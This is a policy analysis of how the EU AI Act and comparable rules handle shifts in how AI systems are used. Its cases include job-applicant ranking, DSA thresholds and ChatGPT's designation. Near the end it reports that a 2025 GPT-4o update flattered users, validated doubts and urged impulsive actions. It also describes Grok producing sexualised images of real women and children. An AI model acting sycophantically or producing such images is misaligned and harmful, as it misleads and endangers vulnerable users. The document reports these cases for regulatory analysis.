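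In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), written for the Brussels think tank CERRE, Daniel Schnurr considers a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer later also uses it for internal promotions, feeds it attendance and performance data, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates. The new data and the video feature could affect accuracy or bias, and therefore compliance. Promotion is a separate use in Annex III, so the intended purpose changes too. If the original assessment didn't anticipate these changes, they are likely to be substantial modifications.

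The answer is less clear if the retailer leaves the system unchanged but starts using it to fill all its vacancies, including senior ones. Ranking outside applicants is still the same Annex III use. But the provider assessed the system only for entry-level jobs, and a scoring method that works for shelf-stackers may work badly for accountants. CERRE asks for guidance on how far a system's purpose can expand within one listed use before the change becomes substantial.

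Pure context drift is hard to fit into Article 3(23) because the definition requires a change to the AI system. An employer whose recruiters stop reading low-ranked applications has not obviously changed the system, though one could argue that it has, because human oversight is one of the high-risk requirements. CERRE suggests that official guidance could list organisational changes that may affect compliance, including changes to human oversight. If the Commission agreed, an employer's decision to drop human review might count as a substantial modification. But recruiters can also stop checking without anyone deciding that they should, and it would then be hard to date the modification.

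### Changes the provider planned in advance

Under Article 43(4), a system that continues to learn after release does not need a new assessment for changes that its provider determined and documented at the time of the first one. Suppose a provider documents that its ranking system will retrain itself every month on new applications, and shows that the system would still comply if its error rate varied by up to two percentage points. Retraining that kept the error rate within that limit would not require a new assessment, but a rise of five points might, because it would fall outside the plan.

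The provider can therefore choose between a narrow first assessment and a broader one that leaves more room for later changes. It could also make a series of small updates, none substantial on its own. CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider a periodic check of whether such updates have added up to a substantial modification, though this would add work for providers. The check would not cover gradual changes in how people use a system.

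When a modification requires a new conformity assessment, companies don't have to repeat tests on aspects that the modification does not affect, according to the Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on EU product rules.

### When a deployer becomes the provider

A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk (Article 25(1)(b)), or if it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk in a way that makes it high-risk (Article 25(1)(c)). The deployer must then ensure that the system passes a conformity assessment. The retailer that added promotions and video analysis would probably become the provider of the modified system.

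The original provider is no longer the provider of that system, but it has to help the new provider. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, specifies that this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. It also allows authorities to fine a company that breaches this duty. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

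According to CERRE, the Act does not appear to require a deployer to tell the original provider about a modification. The original provider may therefore learn of it only when the new provider asks for help, and a provider with thousands of API customers may never learn of most modifications.

### How a change in use reaches the risk file

A change in how a system is used can lead to a partial reassessment even if the system is already high-risk. Under Article 26, deployers must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it operates and, where relevant, inform the provider. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. They must also report serious incidents. But an employer that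 starts using the system on ten times as many applicants does not have to report the increase if it sees no new risk.

The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to check whether it still complies (Article 72). Where relevant, this includes how the system interacts with other AI systems. CERRE describes a hospital where one system estimates each patient's surgical risk and another uses the estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm after the operation. An update to the first system can make the second less reliable, even though the second has not changed.

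Article 9 requires the provider to review and update its risk management regularly throughout the system's life, using the results of monitoring. The provider must evaluate the risks of intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, along with other risks that the monitoring data reveal. The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by giving users adequate technical information.

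Suppose a provider assessed its ranking system on the assumption that recruiters would read every application, and monitoring shows that most recruiters now open only the top ten. The provider should record this in its risk file and check whether the system ranks good candidates below the top ten. It might then rewrite the instructions or redesign the screen. It does not have to repeat the conformity assessment just because recruiters' habits have changed. But if it concludes that the system no longer complies with the Act, it must correct, disable, withdraw or recall the system (Article 20).

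Correcting the drift could require a new conformity assessment, even though the drift itself did not. For example, the provider might change the software so that recruiters had to open a random sample of low-ranked applications. This change to the system would be a substantial modification if it affected compliance in a way the first assessment had not foreseen. Providers might therefore prefer to issue a warning, even where a redesign would work better.

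Some deployers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use an Annex III system (Article 27). They include public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. Their assessment describes how and how often they will use the system, whom it will affect, what harm it could do and how people will oversee it. A deployer must update any of this information that it considers out of date.

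Article 27 covers changes in use more directly than the other duties because it explicitly mentions the frequency of use and the groups of people affected. If a public hospital bought a system to rank nurses and began using it for doctors, it would have to update its assessment even if the software stayed the same. However, this duty applies only if the hospital itself considers that something has changed. The hospital must notify the authorities of its original results, but the article does not specify whether it must also send them the update.

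| Duty | Who must act | Can a change in use alone set it off? | What it leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and reporting (Article 26) | Deployer | Yes, if it creates a risk or leads to a serious incident | A report, and sometimes suspension of use |
| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Provider | It runs continuously | Evidence on whether the system still complies |
| Risk management (Article 9) | Provider | Yes, if the provider learns of new risks | An updated risk file, and new safeguards if needed |
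| Fundamental rights assessment (Article 27) | Public bodies and certain other deployers | Yes, if the deployer considers its assessment out of date | An updated assessment |
| New conformity assessment (Article 43(4)) | Provider | Probably not | A new formal assessment |

### A writing assistant gains a ranking feature

The duties are harder to assign when the original product is a general tool. Suppose a company sells businesses a writing assistant for drafting and summarising documents. The high-risk rules already apply, but the assistant was not high-risk at launch.

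In the simplest version, the provider adds a button that ranks a folder of CVs. The provider now intends the assistant to be used for evaluating candidates, so it must complete a conformity assessment before releasing the feature. This is a first assessment, because the writing assistant did not need one before. The provider must also set up risk management and monitoring. If it later extended the feature to promotions without having planned for this, that would probably be a substantial modification, which would require a new assessment.

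Employers that use the button become deployers of a high-risk system. They have to monitor it, oversee it and tell applicants they are using it. A public hospital would also have to assess its effect on fundamental rights, but an ordinary retailer would not.

### One employer sets the assistant up to rank applicants

Now suppose the provider adds nothing, but an employer writes a detailed prompt template and connects the assistant to its applicant database to get a ranked shortlist for each vacancy. CERRE considers a similar case, in which a company builds a recruiting tool on a general system, and concludes that the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25(1)(c). The change of purpose is enough to make the company the provider, even if the general system stays the same.

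The employer would have to carry out the conformity assessment and also meet a deployer's duties. The assistant would remain an ordinary system for the original provider's other customers. A small employer might find the assessment almost impossible without information from the original provider, which could refuse to help under Article 25(2) if it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

Article 25(4) requires suppliers of systems and components used in a high-risk system to agree in writing with its provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. This paragraph has no matching exception for suppliers that ruled out high-risk uses, so CERRE considers it unclear whether they must still help the provider.

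### Many users simply start ranking applicants

In the last version, recruiters at thousands of companies paste CVs into the assistant and ask which candidates look best, without anyone adding a feature or setting anything up. This is pure context drift, and it is unclear whether anyone has to assess the new use.

The provider's position depends mainly on how it has described the product. Under paragraph 12 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose is deemed to include those uses, particularly if they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. On this reading, a company that advertised its assistant for "any office task" should have completed a conformity assessment before selling it. The recruiters' behaviour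 would be evidence that the use was foreseeable, but the duty would have existed from the start.

The provider could not avoid this just by excluding the high-risk use in its terms of service. The European Commission says that such an exclusion fails if the provider's examples or marketing promote that use. For instance, if the provider advertised that "5,000 HR teams choose their candidates with our assistant", it would have changed the intended purpose, and the assistant would become high-risk.

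If the provider has clearly and consistently excluded ranking candidates, employers can become providers only if they have modified the system's intended purpose, which the Act defines by what the provider says about the system. A recruiter who types a question hasn't obviously modified that purpose, but an employer that instructs all its recruiters to use the assistant for every vacancy comes closer to doing so. CERRE leaves open a similar case, in which recruiters use a general assistant to summarise and compare candidates but still rank them by hand.

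A low threshold could make thousands of employers responsible for conformity assessments that few could carry out. But if the threshold is high, an employer could avoid the rules by never formally setting up the ranking tool, even though applicants would face much the same risk of unfair rejection.

If the assistant never becomes high-risk, Articles 9, 26, 27 and 72 do not apply to it. Its provider then has no duty under these rules to monitor whether customers have begun using it to rank applicants, although a provider that sells a product for ranking must monitor that product. If the underlying model is among the most advanced, its developer may still have to respond under the code of practice, but only to systemic risks.

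### Does "intended purpose" suit general tools?

CERRE argues that the rules on substantial modification work differently for general-purpose systems, because applying them means comparing a changed system with one that its provider has already assessed for a defined purpose. A general assistant usually has no such assessment to serve as a baseline, so it is hard to say how far its use has changed.

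AI agents make the problem worse because they can enter a high-risk area without anyone having chosen that purpose. For example, an employer might tell an agent to fill a vacancy without specifying how, and the agent might then rank the applicants. CERRE considers Article 25(1)(c) poorly suited to such cases and asks the Commission to explain who would be responsible. It also asks the Commission to address general tools that staff gradually come to use for high-risk work in their everyday tasks.

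The CERRE series received support from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in how broadly the Commission interprets the rules. Schnurr wrote the paper in a personal capacity. His point about the missing baseline follows from the wording of the Act, so the companies' interest matters more for his recommendation that the Commission keep routine changes outside the regime.

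Defenders of the Act can reply that Article 9 requires providers to evaluate reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose. Article 3(13) defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. For example, the provider of a system that ranks job applicants must consider that busy recruiters are likely to accept its shortlists without checking them.

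This is a good reply for systems that are already high-risk, but not for a general assistant that isn't, because Article 9 doesn't apply to it. The draft guidelines would bring many such tools within the rules, but they also make it harder to separate purpose from misuse. Paragraph 10 places foreseeable misuse outside the intended purpose, while paragraph 12 counts the fact that a use is foreseeable as a reason to include it in that purpose.

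The two paragraphs are compatible if ranking counts as misuse when the provider has consistently ruled it out, and as part of the intended purpose when it hasn't. But whether ranking is misuse would then depend more on the provider's documents than on what people do. Providers would have a strong reason to write careful exclusions and much less reason to check whether customers respected them.

### When the rules apply, and to which systems

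The amended Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament and Council postponed the main high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. They did not change the definition of substantial modification or the duty to carry out a new conformity assessment. The postponement does not cover Articles 43 and 72, but these articles can have little practical effect until the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply.

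Providers must still include a written post-market monitoring plan in their technical documentation. The original Act required the Commission to set a binding template for the plan. Under the amended Article 72(3), the Commission will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III rules begin. This gives providers more freedom to decide what to monitor. The guidance could recommend that they track who uses a system, for what tasks and with how much supervision, but the amended text does not require it to.

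Other guidance is also unfinished. The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification in May 2026. It planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. The guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which should explain when a deployer becomes a provider. In June, CERRE reported that guidance on substantial modification was in preparation.

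Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act generally applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

This exemption depends on design, so a change in use does not end it. A provider that launches a ranking system in November 2027 could sell the same version to ten times as many private employers in 2029 and keep the exemption, which also covers later copies of the same type and model. Even if those employers stopped checking the results, neither they nor the provider would have to reassess the system under the high-risk rules. But the exemption would probably not protect an employer that turned an old writing assistant into a ranking tool after December 2027, because the assistant was not a high-risk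 system before that date.

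## Do other rules set off a new assessment when use grows or shifts?

Several other rules can require a new assessment when use grows or shifts. Two EU rules depend on the number of users, so they respond to growth but not to changes in what people do with a service. Rules on child safety, data protection, medicines and bank models depend on who uses a product or what they use it for, so a change in use can trigger them even when the product stays the same. Those rules weren't designed for general-purpose AI, and US bank regulators have explicitly excluded generative AI from theirs.

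### 10,000 business users under the AI Act

The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it is below the compute threshold, as long as its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists seven criteria for this decision, two of which concern the number of users. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once its developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. It also considers the number of registered end-users, but the annex sets no figure for this.

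Reaching 10,000 registered business users does not by itself make a model a systemic risk, because Recital 111 of the Act calls for an overall assessment of the criteria. A small model that 10,000 shops use to write product descriptions would meet the presumption, but the Commission could still conclude that it poses no systemic risk.

The developer knows how many business customers it has, but it doesn't have to tell the Commission when the number reaches 10,000. Article 52 requires it to notify the Commission within two weeks when a model meets the compute condition, but has no similar requirement for user numbers. The Commission would have to ask for the figures or receive an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. If the Commission then designated the model as having systemic risk, the developer would take on the duties for such models.

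Once a model is designated, further growth does not change its status, and the largest models are classed as systemic from the start because of their training compute. The count therefore matters mainly for smaller and cheaper models, which may also fall outside the code of practice's six-month updates.

Annex XIII also mentions a model's autonomy and the tools it can access, which the European Commission says can be decisive for models that power agents. But the annex lists both under evaluations of capabilities, so they seem to concern what a model can do rather than how firms use it. They would probably not change if 10,000 firms that had used a model to draft emails began letting it pay invoices without review.

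### 45 million monthly users under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. Its strictest duties apply to services that the Commission designates for averaging at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Platforms and search engines must publish their user numbers at least every six months, so the Commission can see when one passes the threshold.

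A service designated because of its user count has four months to assess its systemic risks. Under Article 34, it must repeat the assessment at least once a year and before it launches features "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. The yearly assessment can pick up context drift, because Article 34 covers risks that come from how people use a service as well as from its design.

Two hypothetical cases show which changes the count can detect. Both start with a chatbot that has 40 million monthly users in the EU, who each have 20 conversations a month. The user is in emotional distress in 2% of conversations, and one in every 1,000 of these includes a harmful reply. The rate in all other conversations is one in 100,000. In the first case the service gains users, and in the second more of its existing users turn to it in distress.

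| | Monthly users | Conversations in distress | Harmful replies per month | Reaches 45 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 million | 2% | 23,840 | No |
| More users, same mix | 50 million | 2% | 29,800 | Yes |
| Same users, different mix | 40 million | 10% | 87,200 | No |

Growth raises the number of harmful replies by 25% and leads to designation. The change in mix raises that number to about 3.7 times the original, but the company still has 40 million users, so it has no new duty. If it already had 50 million users, it would have to consider the new mix in its next yearly assessment. A user count is therefore a reasonable way to decide which companies should reassess regularly, but a poor way to decide when to reassess.

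### ChatGPT's designation

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. It was the first AI chatbot to receive this status, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. The Commission considers it a search engine because it can search the web to answer questions. OpenAI reported an average of about 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT search for the six months to 31 March 2026, more than three times the threshold for designation.

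OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. The assessment must cover negative effects on minors and on users' physical and mental well-being, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The DSA can therefore cover some slow-developing harms that worst-case capability tests leave out, such as reliance on a chatbot for emotional support.

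The trigger was slow, though. OpenAI had already reported about 120.4 million users for the six months to 30 September 2025. The deadline for ChatGPT search's first assessment will fall at least 15 months after it exceeded the threshold.

It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the assessment must cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that the duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, so a conversation about loneliness that involves no web search might not be covered. However, Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that the Commission can examine the functions behind ChatGPT and related systems "where applicable". A broad reading of "related systems" would cover much more of the product.

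Counting people also works badly for agents. A person who stops using ChatGPT search and hands the same research to a separate agent might drop out of the count, even though the agent acts with less supervision. The Commission can revoke a designation if a service stays below 45 million users for a year. ChatGPT search would have to lose about 72% of its EU users to fall that low, but a service just above the threshold could lose its designation while its users were moving to riskier work.

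### The Grok case

The DSA requires designated platforms to assess risks before they deploy a major new feature. The Commission opened a case on 26 January 2026 about Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which was already a designated platform. It is examining whether X carried out and submitted a specific risk assessment before deploying Grok's functions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images*. The €120 million fine X received a month earlier concerned other matters, including advertising transparency and researchers' access to data.

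Use of Grok had changed abruptly a few weeks before. On 31 December 2025, Elon Musk, who owns X, shared an image that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Users then asked the chatbot to undress real photos of women and children, and X did not restrict the feature until 8 January. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites an estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. A large part of the surge came from users copying one another, but it was probably not pure context drift, since X and its sister company xAI had been adding image tools to Grok in the preceding months.

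A yearly assessment is too slow for a surge that lasts nine days. Except in a crisis that threatens public security or health, nothing in the DSA would have required X to write a new assessment on 2 January because of what its users were doing, though X still had to keep reducing the risks it faced. The best chance to prevent the harm was before launch, when X could have asked what people were likely to do with a tool that edits photos of strangers.

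X did not consider this in its regular assessments either. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) writes that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a possible risk, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it. X could reply that the law does not define "related system", which is why she wants the Commission to define it in this case.

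The Commission had not announced a decision by 3 December 2026. The decision will also matter for ChatGPT, because a company allowed to leave an integrated product out of its yearly assessment could omit the product whose use is changing fastest.

### When more children use a service

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 can require a new assessment when the makeup of a service's users changes. Providers must assess whether children are likely to use their service. If they conclude that children are not, section 36 requires them to repeat this children's access assessment at least once a year. They must also repeat it before making a significant change to the service, or if they have evidence that their age checks have become less effective or that the number of children using the service has increased significantly.

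A provider may therefore have to reassess a service it has not changed. If a million teenagers replace a million adults on a chatbot, the number of users stays the same, but the provider must reassess whether children are likely to use it. If the provider concludes that they are, it must assess the risks to them and protect them from harmful content.

The provider itself has to notice the change, and its evidence may be poor. A company that checks ages has reasonably good data, but one that lets people chat without an account may have little more than complaints from parents and a drop in traffic during school hours. The Act does not set a percentage for a significant increase, so a provider with weak evidence can also argue that the increase was small.

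This trigger depends only on the number of children using the service, so if children who already use a chatbot for homework begin to treat it as a companion, the result of the access assessment stays the same. But the provider must keep its separate assessment of risks to children up to date. The Act covers only some AI products. Ofcom, the regulator, explained in November 2024 that the Act applied to chatbots that search multiple websites or let users share content with one another.

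### When the risk to personal data changes

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a broader trigger. An organisation must carry out an impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk for people. Under Article 35(11), it must where necessary review whether the processing still follows that assessment, "at least when there is a change of the risk". A change in use that changes the risk is therefore enough, even if the software stays the same.

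For example, a clinic might assess an assistant that drafts appointment letters, and find a year later that therapists are pasting in their session notes. The assistant hasn't changed, but a leak would now do much more harm, so the clinic should review its assessment. Guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2017 support this reading. They mention changes in the organisational or social context, such as when automated decisions start to affect people more.

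The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. Here that is the clinic, which can ask its staff what they do. If the review shows a high risk that the clinic cannot reduce, it must consult the data protection authority.

The AI developer usually acts only as a processor for such a customer. It must help the clinic with its assessment, but it doesn't have to review the risk across all its customers. If a thousand clinics start using the system in the same new way, each has to notice its own change, although only the developer may be able to see the overall pattern. For a consumer chatbot, the developer is normally the controller, and a large rise in conversations about health could require it to review its own assessment. Even then, the GDPR covers only risks that arise from processing personal data. An agent that shut down a factory's machines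 could cause great harm without raising the risk to anyone's data.

### When a bank's customers change

Banks use statistical models to estimate, for instance, how likely a borrower is to default. These estimates can become unreliable when the borrowers change. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) called it essential for banks to evaluate whether changes in products, activities, clients or market conditions required them to adjust or replace a model. Banks also had to check that a model was valid for any use beyond its original scope, and to review each model at least once a year.

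Suppose a bank built its model on data about salaried employees and then began lending to freelancers. The formula hasn't changed, but the model may underestimate how often freelancers miss payments. Under the 2011 guidance, the new borrowers would have been a reason to re-examine the model.

In April 2026, the regulators replaced this guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Monitoring still means checking whether a model performs as expected when products, clients or markets may have changed. If a bank uses a model beyond its original application, sound practice includes considering further analysis of the new use and reviewing existing controls. A bank may give very little oversight to a model it considers immaterial, but should watch for conditions under which its use could become material.

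The last of these ideas could be useful for AI because it lets an organisation treat most uses lightly while looking for the few that have become important. The new guidance is weaker in other ways. It sets no yearly minimum, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for not following it, though they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

A bank is in a good position to apply such a trigger because it knows who its customers are, what it uses each model for and, eventually, whether borrowers repay. It can therefore compare a model's predictions with actual repayments, separately for employees and freelancers.

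The new guidance does not apply to generative or agentic AI. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, describes these technologies as new and rapidly evolving and announces a plan to ask for information about how banks use them. On 4 November, the OCC published a separate framework to help its examiners evaluate these technologies. According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, the framework's considerations include whether a bank understands what each system is authorised to do and what information it can access.

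The OCC's AI supervisory framework has four illustrative risk tiers, which reflect how independently a system acts and how much harm it could do. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one of the OCC's examples, in which a simple agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. An unchanged model could therefore move to a higher tier if staff gave it permission to make payments. But the framework creates no new requirements, so the move would not oblige the bank to reassess the model.

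### When doctors prescribe a medicine for something else

Doctors often prescribe medicines off-label, meaning for conditions, patients or doses that the regulator did not approve. The international guideline ICH E2C(R2) covers such use in the periodic safety reports that companies write about marketed medicines. Each report estimates how many people have taken the medicine, broken down where possible by age, sex, dose, region and the condition it was meant to treat. This breakdown is close to the shares of use in the earlier formula for expected harm.

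The guideline also requires the company to describe patterns of use that it becomes aware of and considers relevant to interpreting the safety data, such as overdose, misuse and off-label use. One of its examples is an epilepsy drug that doctors prescribe to prevent migraines. The company does not have to find every off-label use. An EU regulation from 2012 goes further and requires an analysis of actual use, based on all the data the company has, that shows, where appropriate, how that use differs from the approved use.

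By default, EU companies submit these reports every six months for the first two years after launch, yearly for the next two and every three years after that. The date triggers each report, but the rules on content require companies to consider how use has changed. Anthropic's Risk Reports follow a similar timetable but don't have to include figures on changes in use.

Drug companies know how much they sell and can often buy data on prescriptions. They also receive reports of side effects from doctors and patients. After evaluating a safety report, regulators can require new warnings, restrict the medicine's use or suspend its sale.

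A company has 70 days to submit a six-month report on a medicine, so more than eight months can pass before regulators learn of a change that began at the start of the period. Later in the medicine's life, the delay can exceed three years unless the company reports an urgent safety problem separately.

### Why knowledge of off-label use does not change a US medical device's purpose

US device law treats a similar situation differently. A company generally needs new clearance for a major change to a device's intended use. But under 21 CFR 801.4, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised in 2021, regulators will not treat a company as intending an unapproved use "based solely on" its knowledge that health care providers use the device for that purpose.

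For example, a company might sell software cleared to look for strokes in adults' brain scans, and learn from support calls that several hospitals also use it on children. The company's knowledge alone does not give the software a new intended use. If its sales staff began recommending the software to children's hospitals, that would be further evidence of intent, and the company would probably need a new clearance.

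The argument for this rule is that doctors can lawfully use devices off-label, and the company can't stop them. If knowledge alone created a new intended use, a hospital could put the company in breach of the law, and the company would have a good reason to avoid learning how customers used its products. The argument against it is that a company can profit for years from a use it knows about but has never tested. Before 2021, the regulation at least stated that a company that knew of such a use had to provide adequate labelling for it.

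The company still generally has to tell the FDA within 30 days if it learns that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, including injuries from off-label use. But this duty applies only after someone has been hurt, whereas a medicine's safety report can describe a new pattern of use before there is any evidence of harm.

The medicine rules also show that regulators can require a company to disclose and analyse new uses without treating each one as a new product that needs approval. An AI rule could do the same. Developers would have less to lose from measuring use if a change in use led to an updated risk assessment rather than automatically requiring a new authorisation.

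| Rule | Who must notice | Main data they hold | What must follow | Does a change in the kind of use set it off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annex XIII | The Commission | Customer numbers it obtains from the developer | A decision on designation | Probably not |
| DSA, 45 million users | The service and the Commission | Published user numbers | Designation, then a risk assessment within four months | No, but later yearly assessments cover use |
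| Online Safety Act, section 36 | The service | Age checks, complaints, traffic | A new children's access assessment | Yes, if many more children use the service |
| GDPR, Article 35(11) | The organisation in control of the data | Its own records and staff | A review of the impact assessment | Yes, if the risk changes |
| US guidance on bank models | The bank | Its customers, products and losses | Extra analysis, though the guidance is not binding | Yes |
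| Medicine safety reports | The manufacturer | Sales, prescriptions, side effects | A description in the next report | Not immediately, but reports cover use |
| US device rules on intended use | The manufacturer | Sales, complaints, injury reports | Nothing, if it only knows of the use | No |

### Where the comparison with general-purpose AI breaks down

Off-label use of a medicine is easy to define because the label lists the approved uses. A general-purpose model usually has no such list, so almost nothing that people do with it is clearly off-label. A developer could use the assumptions in its Model Report as a baseline, but it writes those assumptions itself and can make them broad enough to cover nearly any use.

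Chatbots also have more uses than drugs. A drug company may have to describe a handful of patterns, each involving a recognised medical condition. People use a chatbot for thousands of tasks, and a report that listed every new one would be too long to be useful. The developer would have to use more judgment than a drug company counting prescriptions, and concentrate on changes that affect risk, such as a rise in unsupervised agents or in questions about drug doses.

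AI developers have more detailed data on use than drug companies, because they can analyse conversations, but they know much less about what happens afterwards. A chatbot's developer may see that someone asked whether to stop taking a medicine, but never learn whether that person stopped or became ill. Banks see both the decision and the result. If a developer releases a model's weights, it may see neither the use nor the outcome.

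The rules for medicines and devices also rely on professionals. A doctor who prescribes a drug off-label is responsible for that choice, can watch for side effects and knows where to report them. The FDA's rule on knowledge refers to use by health care providers. A student who relies on a chatbot for medical advice has no professional overseeing that use, so there is less reason to let the developer disregard what it knows about that use.

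Some of the timetables would also be too slow for AI. Reports every six months may be enough when doctors adopt a new treatment gradually, since each new patient has to see a doctor first, but a company can give thousands of AI agents access to its email in an afternoon.

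## Has a change in use ever led a developer to reassess?

A change in use contributed to at least one published reassessment, which OpenAI carried out in 2025 after people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, but a faulty model update drew attention to the problem. No developer appears to have published a reassessment prompted only by people using an unchanged model differently. In the other documented cases, the company was responding to a new model, an attack or incidents in its own tests.

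### ChatGPT and personal advice

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback for two days, concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

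The immediate cause was a change in the model. OpenAI had started training it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believes this and other changes together weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. None of its release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the small group of users who had tried it seemed to like it.

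Use had changed too. OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons was recognising that people had started using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had seen less of a year earlier. In terms of the earlier formula, the update raised the rate of harmful replies after a year in which more of ChatGPT's use had shifted to conversations where such replies could do serious damage. OpenAI gave no figures for this shift and did not explain how it had noticed it.

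A few days earlier, OpenAI had admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it "did not fully account for how users’ interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time". This is weaker evidence of context drift than it may seem, because OpenAI was contrasting these interactions with short-term feedback. It probably meant that a reply can please someone today and still serve them badly over months of conversation.

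OpenAI's researchers already had some evidence of the new use. Two studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had found that people were turning to chatbots to cope with difficult situations, according to Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025). OpenAI also had research projects on emotional reliance, but had not made them part of its release process, so no rule required the people who approved releases to act on this evidence. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

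Restoring the old model could not undo the change in use. People kept asking it for personal advice, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reported that the older version also had problems with sycophancy. In August, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o, but acknowledged that the company's safeguards needed strengthening in long conversations. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* then described a plan to send conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower reasoning model.

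### The tests OpenAI added in October

In late October, OpenAI published its first estimates of how many people showed signs of distress in their conversations, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the percentage of replies in tests that did not break OpenAI's policies, for both the August version of GPT-5 and an update released on 3 October.

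| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Test score, August version | Test score, October version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50.7% | 97.6% |

These small percentages represent many people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and 0.15% of that is 750,000. The Decoder estimates that about three million people are affected each week in total, though some people show more than one of these signs.

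OpenAI already had the test for suicidal intent when it launched the August version. The tests for emotional reliance and for psychosis, mania and delusions were new, and OpenAI ran them on the August version after its release. This counts as a reassessment of a model already in use, and the model did worst in the areas that OpenAI had not tested before release.

The scores exaggerate how badly the model behaved in ordinary use, because OpenAI built the new tests around cases its existing models handled poorly. The improvement is also hard to judge from the tests alone, because OpenAI used the same definitions of good and bad replies to train the new version and to test it. OpenAI estimates that unsatisfactory replies in these areas fell by 65% to 80% in actual traffic.

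OpenAI needed the new tests partly because many people were bringing emotional crises to a product whose release checks covered only some of those crises. The April update alone can't explain the need, since OpenAI had withdrawn it months earlier and GPT-5 still did badly on the new tests, despite being less sycophantic than GPT-4o by OpenAI's account. OpenAI had also acknowledged failures in sensitive conversations by then, so reports of harm probably influenced the company as much as the change in use did.

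OpenAI now includes both tests in its standard checks, which apply to new models, not old ones whose use has changed. The tests also cover only the most acute kinds of emotional use. Around 10% of chats seem to be about emotions, according to a Washington Post analysis cited by Axios.

### A long-running model inside OpenAI

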